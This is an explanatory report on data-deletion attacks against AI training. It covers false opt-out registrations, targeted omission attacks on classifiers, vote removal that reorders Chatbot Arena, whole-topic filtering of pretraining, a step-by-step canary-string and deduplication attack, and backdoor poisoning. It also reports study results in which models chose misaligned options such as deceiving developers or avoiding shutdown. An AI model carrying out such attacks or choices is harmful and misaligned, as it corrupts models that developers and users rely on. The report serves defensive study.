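Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, reviewed several opt-out methods and objected that Spawning AI's "do not train" registry "enables fraud" because it doesn't check identity or ownership. It also thought that entering individual web addresses and images by hand would not work at scale. Writing for a technology-industry policy site, Wham (2026) warns in *Copyright & AI* that compulsory but ineffective opt-out methods would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and would prefer international standards.

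Bitkom's main complaint about information embedded in files is instead that publishers and others often remove it and that privacy concerns deter people from adding it. Embedded information could also be false, since someone could download a picture, insert a reservation and post the altered file. A developer that obeyed the reservation would lose that copy but could still use the others, so the damage would be much smaller than from a false registry entry.

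Bitkom's members would benefit from opt-outs that are cheap to process, so they have a reason to favour robots.txt. The fraud objection is still sound for a registry without checks, because it follows from the registry's design. Requiring proof could address the objection in the proposed EU registry, but it would mean more work for the people who use it.

Rightsholders already find opting out too much work. When the British government proposed a similar system in December 2024, respondents told it that individuals and small businesses could not opt out across many platforms and copies, according to Pinsent Masons. The government has since shelved the proposal. The Commission's study likewise found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used open licences, told the Commission in *Key Issues*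 (2026) that no agreed standard exists and that developers do not respect robots.txt. It proposed a common standard and an EU registry.

Studies disagree on how well AI developers comply with robots.txt. Research that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite found that the major AI crawlers generally obey the file, but other work found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some crawlers pose as others. The publishers' association STM doubts that a registry would solve this problem. In its response to the feasibility study, *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM calls the proposed registry expensive to build and maintain and says the proposal leaves open how far AI companies will comply.

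Both sides therefore have reasons to resist identity checks, even though Bitkom criticises Spawning's registry for lacking them. Somebody has to pay for the checks, and requiring proof of authorship will discourage some freelance illustrators as well as impostors. If the registry required little proof from large publishers and collecting societies and more from unknown individuals, it would stop more fraud but also burden the creators with the fewest resources.

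### Ways to check who is opting out

The Commission has not yet chosen a design. At a conference in September 2026, one of its officials presented a plan in which the EU's Intellectual Property Office would run a central lookup service and other organisations, such as collecting societies or national bodies, would register works. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* that a pilot is planned. Collecting societies know their members, so they could recognise many false claims. But a fraudster would need to find only one registration body with weak checks.

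CommonsDB, the project that organised the conference, has built a working registry that uses ISCC codes. It records public domain and openly licensed works, not opt-outs. Over 18 months it processed more than 6.5 million declarations from five suppliers, including the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Each supplier signs its declarations with a digital certificate linked to a verified identity, so anyone who finds an error can trace it to the supplier. The project also showed that a copy of the entire registry fits on an ordinary desktop computer, where a developer could check works without delay.

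These results show that fingerprint lookups and signed declarations can work at that scale. They are weaker evidence about fraud, because the five suppliers were well-known institutions with little reason to lie, while an open registry would have to verify strangers. A signature doesn't show that a claim is true, but it identifies who made it, so the victim of a false claim would have somebody to sue.

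CommonsDB could also help protect public documents. If a museum or government agency had declared a work to be in the public domain, an unknown person's opt-out for the same fingerprint would conflict with a verified record, and the EU registry could hold the opt-out for review.

The Stack, a dataset of source code for training AI, already ties opt-out requests to an identity. Its code comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. BigCode, the open research project that assembled the dataset, lets programmers check whether it contains their code and ask for removal by posting a request from their GitHub account. The account name shows whether the requester controls the GitHub project that contains the code, so no passport is necessary. The Stack's terms also require users to switch to the newest usable version, so that removals reach people who downloaded an earlier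 one.

This check works because the same account published the code and posted the request. No equivalent check exists for a newspaper article that appears on 40 websites. The check also protects honest programmers less than a fingerprint would, because a request from one account doesn't cover copies of the same code in other accounts.

| Opt-out method | What the requester has to control | What one false opt-out could exclude |
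|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | The website | Pages on that website |
| Information embedded in a file | A copy of the file | That copy and any made from it |
| The Stack | A GitHub account | Code under that account |
| Proposed EU registry | Not yet decided | Every copy with a matching fingerprint |

The Commission's wider consultation on copyright and AI closed on 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The planned pilot could measure the risk of fraud directly by having testers try to register works they do not own with each participating body and count how many false claims reach the central lookup service.

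## Removing selected examples to make a classifier fail

A false opt-out can remove a whole website, even if the attacker cares about only one page. In an omission attack, the attacker works out which training examples a model relies on for one particular answer and gets only those removed. Researchers have mostly tested this on *classifiers*, which sort inputs into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Each training example for a classifier consists of an input and a label that names its class.

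### The attack as a formula

The attacker chooses a target input x, whose correct label is y, and looks for a set of examples R such that

R ⊆ D, |R| ≤ k and f(x; D \ R) ≠ y

D is the full training dataset, and R is the set of examples the attacker removes. R ⊆ D means that every example in R comes from D, so the attacker can only take data away. |R| is the number of examples removed, and k is the largest number the attacker can remove. D \ R is the data that remains, and f(x; D \ R) is the label that a classifier trained on that data gives to the input x. The attack succeeds if that label is wrong.

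The attacker does not change the target or any of the remaining examples. Most attackers would also want the classifier to keep working on other inputs, because a general drop in accuracy could alert the developer.

### An example with five neighbours

Some classifiers store their training examples and label a new input by a majority vote of its five nearest neighbours, the stored examples most similar to it. Suppose an attacker targets an input whose correct label is A. Its nearest neighbours are examples labelled A at distances 1, 2 and 3, followed by examples labelled B at distances 4, 5, 6 and 7.

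| Deleted example | Five nearest that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A1, A2, A3, B4, B5 | A wins 3–2 |
| A at distance 1 | A2, A3, B4, B5, B6 | B wins 3–2 |
| B at distance 4 | A1, A2, A3, B5, B6 | A wins 3–2 |

Deleting any one of the three As changes the result because the B at distance 6 replaces it among the five nearest neighbours. Deleting a B would not change the result. Another input's label can change only if the deleted example was one of that input's own five nearest neighbours.

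Duplicates make the attack harder. If the dataset contained two copies of the A at distance 1, A would win by four to one. Deleting one copy would leave A ahead by three to two, so the attacker would have to delete both.

### The first experiments

Guy Barash and colleagues introduced the attack in *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* (2020). Attackers usually tailor data poisoning to one *learner*, or training method, and it often fails against others. The researchers found that omitting fairly few examples worked against a variety of learners.

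In 2021 Barash and colleagues extended the tests to deep learning, decision trees and support vector machines, an older method that draws a boundary between classes. Their datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and IMDB (film reviews). When the attacker knew the learner, more than 80% of attacks succeeded, and in some settings all did. When the attacker did not know the learner, the attack still beat the researchers' benchmark and needed far less computing. Overall accuracy barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably have missed the attack.

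Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, tested a related attack that sends deletion requests to an already trained model. The attacker could choose examples only from an accessible part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, chosen deletions produced the wrong label the attacker wanted in 67% to 82% of attempts, depending on the unlearning method, while random deletions did so in 4% to 13%. The 67% was for SISA, which is closest to the attack in the formula because it is an exact unlearning method.

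Zhao and colleagues also chose deletions using one image-recognition network and applied them to a different one. These attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, although the goal was easier because any wrong label counted as a success. An attacker may therefore be able to choose deletions using a substitute model.

### Predicting a deletion's effect without retraining

Attackers cannot simply try every possible set of deletions. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that testing every way of removing 16 data points from 16,500 would take over 10^46 years at one second per test. Researchers therefore use *influence estimates*, which predict the effect of a deletion from the existing model. For a single example z, the estimate is

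I(z) = ∇L(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) for its error on the training example z, and L(θ) for its error on the attacker's target. ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast an error changes as each parameter changes. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means to multiply the two lists on either side entry by entry and add the products.

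The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇ℓ(z, θ) measures how strongly z pulled on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far the parameters would move if z were deleted, and ∇L(θ) converts that movement into a change in the target's error. If I(z) is positive, deleting z should make the model worse on the target. The attacker can calculate I(z) for every example and delete the k with the highest values.

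*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) explains that influence functions calculate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, then extend that result in a straight line to estimate the effect of removing the example completely. The real effect usually follows a curve.

A model that learns the average of ten numbers shows the resulting error. Suppose eight of the numbers are 0 and two are 10, so θ = 2. If the attacker wants to change θ itself, ∇L = 1. If the training loss on each number is half its squared difference from θ, then H = 10 and the gradient for one of the 10s is 2 − 10 = −8. The estimated effect of deleting it is −8 ÷ 10 = −0.8. The average actually falls from 2 to 1.11, a change of −0.89.

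### Why the effects of deletions do not add up

The standard estimate for a group of deletions is the sum of the individual estimates. In the example, the estimated change in the average from deleting both 10s is −1.6. The real change is −2, because only zeros remain. Even the exact individual effects add up to only −1.78. The second deletion has a larger effect than the first because fewer numbers remain, so each counts for more of the average.

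Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this *amplification*. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, they proved that deleting all c copies of an example has

c(1 − h) ÷ (1 − c·h)

times the effect of deleting one copy. The *leverage* h measures how strongly one copy pulls the model's prediction towards its own label. If h is 0.2, deleting four copies has 16 times the effect of deleting one. A ranking of individual examples could therefore place all four copies low on the list and miss the most damaging set.

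Conversely, two deletions that each help the attacker separately can achieve less together than one of them would alone. Hu and colleagues call this *cancellation*.

Influence estimates are still useful for choosing between groups. In each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples and retrained a simple classifier without each group. The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the effect of removing them, sometimes by a lot. An attacker could use the estimates to pick a harmful group without knowing whether removing it would change the target's label.

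One remedy is to delete the most influential example, refit the model and then choose the next. Huang and colleagues found that only this method passed all their tests on linear regression. Refitting takes little compute for linear regression but a lot for a large neural network. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a correction for each pair of examples, based on how similarly the two affect the target. In six tests, including some on small neural networks, the corrected estimates matched the results of retraining substantially better than simple sums of individual influences did.

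More exact methods trace a prediction back through the entire training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts the effect of removing training data almost perfectly for one specific model. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), such methods need a separate run for every prediction. The paper proposes approximations that take less computation. The separate runs matter more to a developer checking thousands of predictions than to an attacker with one target. But the attacker would need the developer's data and training code, and the developer's next training run might involve different random choices.

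### How many deletions it takes

The number of deletions needed varies greatly from one target to another. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would reverse a prediction. In one case, removing a single unfavourable film review would have been enough to correct the model, which had classed a favourable review as negative, apparently because both contained words such as "sex" and "drugs". An attacker would look for deletions that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

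Most sets were larger. The results below are for simple classifiers that used BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each text into numbers.

| Task | Predictions for which the method found a set | Predictions that changed after retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Student essays | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
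| Tweets | 90% | 68% | 569 |

The search might have missed smaller sets, so these averages may overstate the number of deletions an attacker would need. But they also leave out predictions for which the method found no set, including most predictions about essays. Yang and colleagues tested only simple models with a single best solution, and experiments on language models have removed whole categories of text rather than selected examples.

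The results of statistical studies can depend on even fewer data points. Huang and colleagues cite a trial of small loans to businesses in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the result and made it statistically significant. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, attacked data from the same trial with 20 changes, some of which could be duplications. This moved the estimated effect of the loans on profit from −4.71 to 6.28, which could have persuaded a government to expand the programme. They assumed that the attacker knew both the data and the statistical model. They consider deletion alone far harder to detect than duplication, because an analyst can search for repeated records.

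### Two votes that changed a ranking

A few deletions can also change a public ranking of AI models. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used to rank sports players:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

P is the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j, s_i and s_j are their scores, and e is about 2.718. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a model with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance.

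In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used influence estimates to find the most important votes, then deleted them and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing two of 57,477 votes, about 0.003%, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Those two votes were unusual because in each, a leading GPT-4 version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

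MT-bench, another source of rankings, was much more stable. The researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change its top model. They suggest that it was more stable because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Close scores also make a ranking easier to reverse.

The study concerns rankings calculated from human votes. Deleting the two votes changed which model came first, but it would not have changed either model's answers. Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training, but the study did not test whether a few deletions could change a reward model.

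### What the attacker must know and control

To find which examples affect the target, an attacker needs the training data or a close approximation. This is feasible when the dataset is public, and if it is secret, an attacker could build a partial substitute from Common Crawl. Not knowing which learner was used is a smaller problem, because Zhao and colleagues' attacks transferred well between learners.

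Getting exactly the right examples removed is the harder problem. The formula lets the attacker delete anything in D, but a real attacker can delete only a smaller set C, the examples that some removal channel would delete at the attacker's request. The condition R ⊆ D therefore becomes R ⊆ C. If the three As in the neighbour example came from three newspapers, the attacker would need to control one newspaper's website or get its host or the developer to accept a false claim. If C contained only Bs, no deletion available to the attacker would work.

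Larger sets are much harder to remove by fraud. Suppose an attacker must remove 20 particular examples, each with a different owner, and each false request has a 90% chance of succeeding, independent of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Hidden duplicates that stay in the data would make the attack even less likely to work. Removal channels also process requests by website, work or person, so one request may delete many other examples, and some of those deletions could cancel the intended effect.

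The attacker must also predict what the next dataset will contain. In the neighbour example, if a new A appeared at distance 2.5 after the deletion, the five nearest examples would be three As and two Bs, and the classifier would be right again.

Someone with real authority over a group of similar examples could carry out this attack more easily than an impostor. Suppose a manufacturer had supplied most of the photographs used to train an inspection system to recognise a rare defect. It could withdraw them all with one valid request, and amplification could make their combined effect much larger than estimates for each photograph would indicate. An identity check would not stop this, but the developer could retrain a test copy without the photographs and check it on similar defects before updating the real system. An attacker who owns no useful examples could first plant some, then ask for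 their deletion.

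## Removing whole categories of text from language model training

A classifier's answer can depend on a handful of training examples, but a language model usually learns a fact from many documents. Researchers have therefore tested larger removals by training language models without the documents that mention a fact, or without nearly everything on a subject. These experiments were not attacks, and the researchers ran the training and could delete any document, so the results show only what an attacker could gain if the removal succeeded completely.

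### Rare and common facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied how a model's ability to answer a trivia question depends on the number of training documents relevant to it. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. Searching 2.1 terabytes of text this way took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

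The count is rough. The researchers checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, and 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something useful, and the rest only mentioned both names.

Accuracy still rose strongly with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On a second set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the rarer questions were not simply harder.

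These figures allow a rough estimate of what deletion would achieve. Accuracy rose by about 30 points while the number of documents grew tenfold three times, so each tenfold increase was worth about 10 points. If accuracy rises evenly between the two results, then for n relevant documents

accuracy ≈ 25 + 10 × log₁₀(n ÷ 10)

Here log₁₀ counts factors of ten, so log₁₀(1,000) is 3. For a question with 10,000 relevant documents, the formula gives:

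| Documents deleted | Documents left | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 52% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 35% |
| 9,990 | 10 | 25% |

Deleting half the coverage lowers the score by only about 3 points, and an attacker has to delete nearly all of it to do serious damage. The formula describes averages over many questions, so it can't predict whether a model would lose one particular fact.

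*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar curve from a better-controlled experiment, in which small models were trained on invented facts they could not have learned anywhere else. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared in the training data. The paper suggests that counts like Kandpal and colleagues' may make learning look slower than it is, because they include documents that mention the subject but not the fact. If only a third of the 10,000 documents in the example state the answer, an attacker has about 3,300 to remove, but must first identify them.

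### Retraining without the documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether deleting relevant documents lowers a model's accuracy, which a correlation between document counts and accuracy cannot prove. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, Google's dataset from Common Crawl. They picked 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

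The second model did much worse than the first on questions for which many documents had been removed. It did about as well on questions for which only a few had been removed, because the first model seldom answered those correctly either.

An attacker can most easily remove facts that appear in few documents, but the model may not know those facts anyway, and the facts it knows well tend to appear in too many documents to remove. But larger models learn more from the same text. BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on the questions with the most relevant documents. Today's largest models may therefore know facts that appear in only a few documents, and those facts would be the most practical targets.

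An attacker could estimate how common a fact is in the developer's corpus without seeing the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public collections and found that facts common in one were nearly always common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

Finding all the documents that teach a model something is difficult. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of partly trained models, changed the next batch of data and repeated that part of the training, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. In one test they broke up documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The results supported the link between such documents and what a model learns, but the documents found by available methods did not fully account for what the models could do. An attacker who used the same methods would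 presumably also miss some sources.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared a narrow deletion with a broad one in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training a small English model on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian text, after removing information about 500 facts. The narrow deletion removed every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, for example Albert Einstein and physics. This left enough indirect evidence for the model to learn some of the facts from the Persian text. The broad deletion removed every sentence that mentioned Einstein at all.

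Even the narrow deletion removed about 370 million tokens, or about 740,000 per fact. It also required a list of every spelling and synonym. The software had to search for ten combinations to remove a single fact, because the list had two Persian forms of Einstein's name and five Persian terms for physics.

After the broad deletion, the model failed in Persian on most of the questions it could answer in English. Facts about Iranian and other Persian-speaking subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over. Removing Persian coverage of a provincial politician might therefore leave Persian-speaking users with poor answers even if some English articles survived. The model had 572 million parameters, and much larger models may carry more knowledge from one language to another.

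A model retrained without an article may still predict some of the article's facts. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which tested the removal of Wikipedia articles, separates these facts from those the retrained model cannot predict. The predictable facts can come from general knowledge or from the most similar remaining article. For example, a model trained without any text about a small French town may still correctly predict that its residents pay in euros.

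Deletion might also affect how well a model learns later news. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on models trained further on updated information about people, places and other subjects. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often its subject had appeared in the original training data, and the models never learned some updates about rare subjects. If the link is causal, removing old coverage of a company would make new reporting about it harder to learn, but the study did not test deletion.

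*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* measured the effect of real opt-outs by comparing models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the pages that site owners had closed to crawlers by January 2025. Honouring the opt-outs made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. But excluding major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research, probably because few other sites carry the same material.

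### Dangerous biological knowledge

Thorough filtering can keep nearly an entire subject out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to release open models that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filter worked as follows:

1. Another language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents about risky biology to make a blocklist.
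2. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. The strict filter deleted all flagged documents, which came to 8.42% of those in the main training stage and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage.
4. In a milder version, a small classifier reread the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back, so that stage lost only 4.96%.

The researchers made up the lost text by reusing other documents, so every model trained on the same amount.

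The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they also used a stricter version with 1,076 questions. For this version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than random guessing on the stricter version. The researchers found no noticeable loss on tests of other school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

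The missing knowledge was also hard to add later through *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Most safeguards that developers add after the main training fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

But the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well.

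An equally thorough hostile removal would probably be just as durable, so a developer who discovered it might not be able to repair the model with a little extra training. A chatbot that searches the web could still find the missing text, unless the attacker had also got the pages removed from search results.

An outsider would struggle to remove as much. In a corpus of 100 million documents, which is small by current standards, 8.42% is 8.4 million documents. The two men whom Google sued in 2023 had sent false notices against about 117,000 web addresses. The strict filter deliberately deleted too much, so an attacker who chose carefully could remove fewer documents, but would still need to cover textbooks, journals, lecture notes and forums. Removing text about a single company's safety record would involve far fewer documents than removing text about virology.

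### Text about AI behaviour

Language models learn about AI from their training text, which covers films in which computers turn on their crews. A model asked to act as an AI assistant might therefore imitate the AIs described in that text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the main training data. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents. The documents added for the third version showed AIs behaving badly, while those for the fourth showed AIs considering bad behavior but choosing against it.

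The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them *misaligned*, meaning that the AI would act against its developers' wishes, for instance by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. They based 2,671 scenarios on articles and similar sources, and wrote extra training documents about those situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

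| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI therefore made the model choose the misaligned option less often. Someone who removed AI safety research from the web, hoping to make future models more dangerous, might instead make them less misaligned on this test.

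That attacker would do better to remove only the documents in which AIs behave well, but the study did not test this. Adding such documents had a large effect, which suggests that they matter, but ordinary web text may not contain enough of them for their removal to make much difference.

Developers normally follow the main training with *post-training*, in which they teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Differences between the versions persisted after this stage. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Surprisingly, the version trained on extra stories about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour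 easier to target in post-training.

A developer who noticed a harmful gap in this kind of text could correct it with fairly little training. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of the main training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout.

The scenarios are much simpler than the situations real AI agents face, and a model that picks the right option in them may act differently when it has access to a company's computers. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

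### Toxic text

Developers often filter insults and hate speech out of training data so that their models will not imitate them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this filtering can make a model harder to correct later. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, which is mostly clean, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that having less of it could not explain any harm.

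They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. Another, called *steering*, changes a model's internal signals while it writes, pushing them away from the pattern that represents toxicity. The researchers also tried two common forms of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Automated software scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100:

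| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, though the difference was small for supervised fine-tuning. With steering, results were best when toxic text made up around 10% of the training data, and worse when it made up more.

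Li, Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that a model trained on few toxic examples stores the idea of toxicity mixed up with unrelated ideas, so steering against toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more separately and also gets better at recognising toxic text. Strong steering still made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

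Hosts delete hate speech under their own rules and developers filter out much of the rest, so nobody needs a fraudulent request to remove it. If the finding also holds for large commercial models, the main risk comes from well-meant filtering. An attacker could add to that risk by removing material that quotes abuse to study or condemn it, such as a database of threats sent to journalists.

Experiments on removing safety-relevant text have thus had mixed results. Deleting text about dangerous biology made models safer, deleting discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, and leaving out toxic text made later correction less effective. An attacker who wanted a less safe model could not rely on deleting all safety-relevant text, and might need to retrain models to find out which deletions do harm.

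### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a long, random code that an author puts in a document to ask AI developers not to train on it. Nobody would type it by accident, so software can find marked documents with a simple search. The post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models published in 2022. A model that has seen the test questions in training may score well from memory, so the creators wanted developers to filter the questions out. Other test makers copied the idea. Some AI safety researchers also put canary strings on transcripts of models behaving deceptively, because they do not want later models to imitate the deception.

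No law or common standard requires developers to comply. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, Anthropic says it filtered on two well-known canary strings and dropped "documents or collections of associated documents" that contained them. Dave Orr, who says he has direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models, wrote in a comment on the post that Google instead looks for the text of the test questions, whether or not a canary string is present. He considers this the stronger method but would use both himself.

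Several models can recite the BIG-bench canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 does so reliably, which is unsurprising given Google's method. Claude Opus 4.5 can also recite it, despite Anthropic's filter. A model that can recite the string must have learned it from some document, but that document could have discussed canary strings without containing any test questions.

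A canary string doesn't show who added it. Anyone who can add text to a page can add one, for example in a reader's comment, a forum reply or a wiki edit. Suppose the maker of a faulty heater finds a forum thread in which owners describe fires. An employee posts a harmless-looking reply that ends with the string. If a crawler copies the thread as one document, a developer that filters on the string will drop the whole thread, including the owners' reports.

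The damage could be greater if a developer also dropped associated documents. Anthropic does not define "associated documents" in the system card. If the term covered every page in the same forum, one reply could lead a developer to remove thousands of threads.

No one is known to have used a canary string this way, and it could fail for several reasons. Many developers strip comments from web pages before training, and a moderator might delete the strange code. The string is also easy to search for, so the forum's owner could find it. It would have no effect on a developer that used only Google's method.

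An attacker who could not edit a page might exploit the removal of duplicates instead. The *Olmo 3* pipeline, for example, keeps only the newest of several near-identical pages. The attack would work like this:

1. The attacker copies an article to a new website and adds a canary string at the end.
2. A crawler collects the copy after it has collected the original.
3. The developer's software sees two near-identical pages and discards the older one, which is the original.
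4. The canary filter then discards the copy.

Running the canary filter before removing duplicates would prevent this attack, because the filter would discard the marked copy and leave the original. The attack is inferred from how such pipelines work, and nobody appears to have tested it. A developer could also guard against false canary strings by logging the documents it drops and having someone check any that do not look like tests, such as news reports.

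### Copies, quotations and machine-written text

Developers themselves have trouble removing every copy of a text they want to exclude. Anthropic used two further methods to keep test questions out of Claude Opus 4.5's training data. For multiple-choice tests, it deleted documents that contained five or more exact question-answer pairs. For longer tests, it deleted documents that overlapped with a test by more than 40%, measured by comparing 20-token sequences.

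Some questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, still ended up in the training corpus. In one case, the model had to give the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. It wrongly calculated the fraction as 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had memorised the answer. An investigation found that rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by other models remained in the corpus despite targeted efforts to remove them.

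The comparison misses reworded text because a sequence matches only if all 20 tokens are the same. If someone changes at least one token in every 20 on a page, no sequence matches, although a reader would recognise the text at once. The comparison also misses quotations. A columnist who quotes the two most damaging sentences of a newspaper investigation passes on its main finding, but those sentences may make up less than a tenth of the column.

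This would be even harder for an outsider, who cannot search the corpus as Anthropic did. A copyright claim against a columnist's own words about the investigation should also be easier to reject, because those words do not copy it.

Information from deleted text can also reach a new model through text written by AI, which developers increasingly use for training. Tice and colleagues, for example, used six existing models to write almost 15 million documents. If one of those models had learned a fact from an article that was later deleted, it could repeat the fact in the new documents, with different wording and at a different web address.

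Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied a related leak in *The Canary's Echo*. Using only text that a fine-tuned model had produced, they could often tell whether a particular record had been in that model's training data. Traces of training data therefore survive in machine-written text, but a trace that a statistical test can detect may be too faint for another model to learn what the record said.

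### Why adding text is usually easier

As a corpus grows, copies make text harder to remove, but they do not hinder an attacker who adds text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents that taught each model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They needed nearly the same number of documents whatever the size of the dataset.

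An attacker has to remove more documents to eliminate a fact from a larger dataset. If 20 documents in the smallest dataset state a fact and it is equally common in the largest, about 870 documents there state it, and the attacker would have to remove nearly all of them. An attacker who planted documents instead would need roughly the same number for either dataset.

The comparison favours adding documents partly because a backdoor is easy to train into a model. The trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other document contradicts the planted ones. Someone who wanted a model to repeat a false claim about a well-known company might need many more documents to outweigh the accurate reporting.

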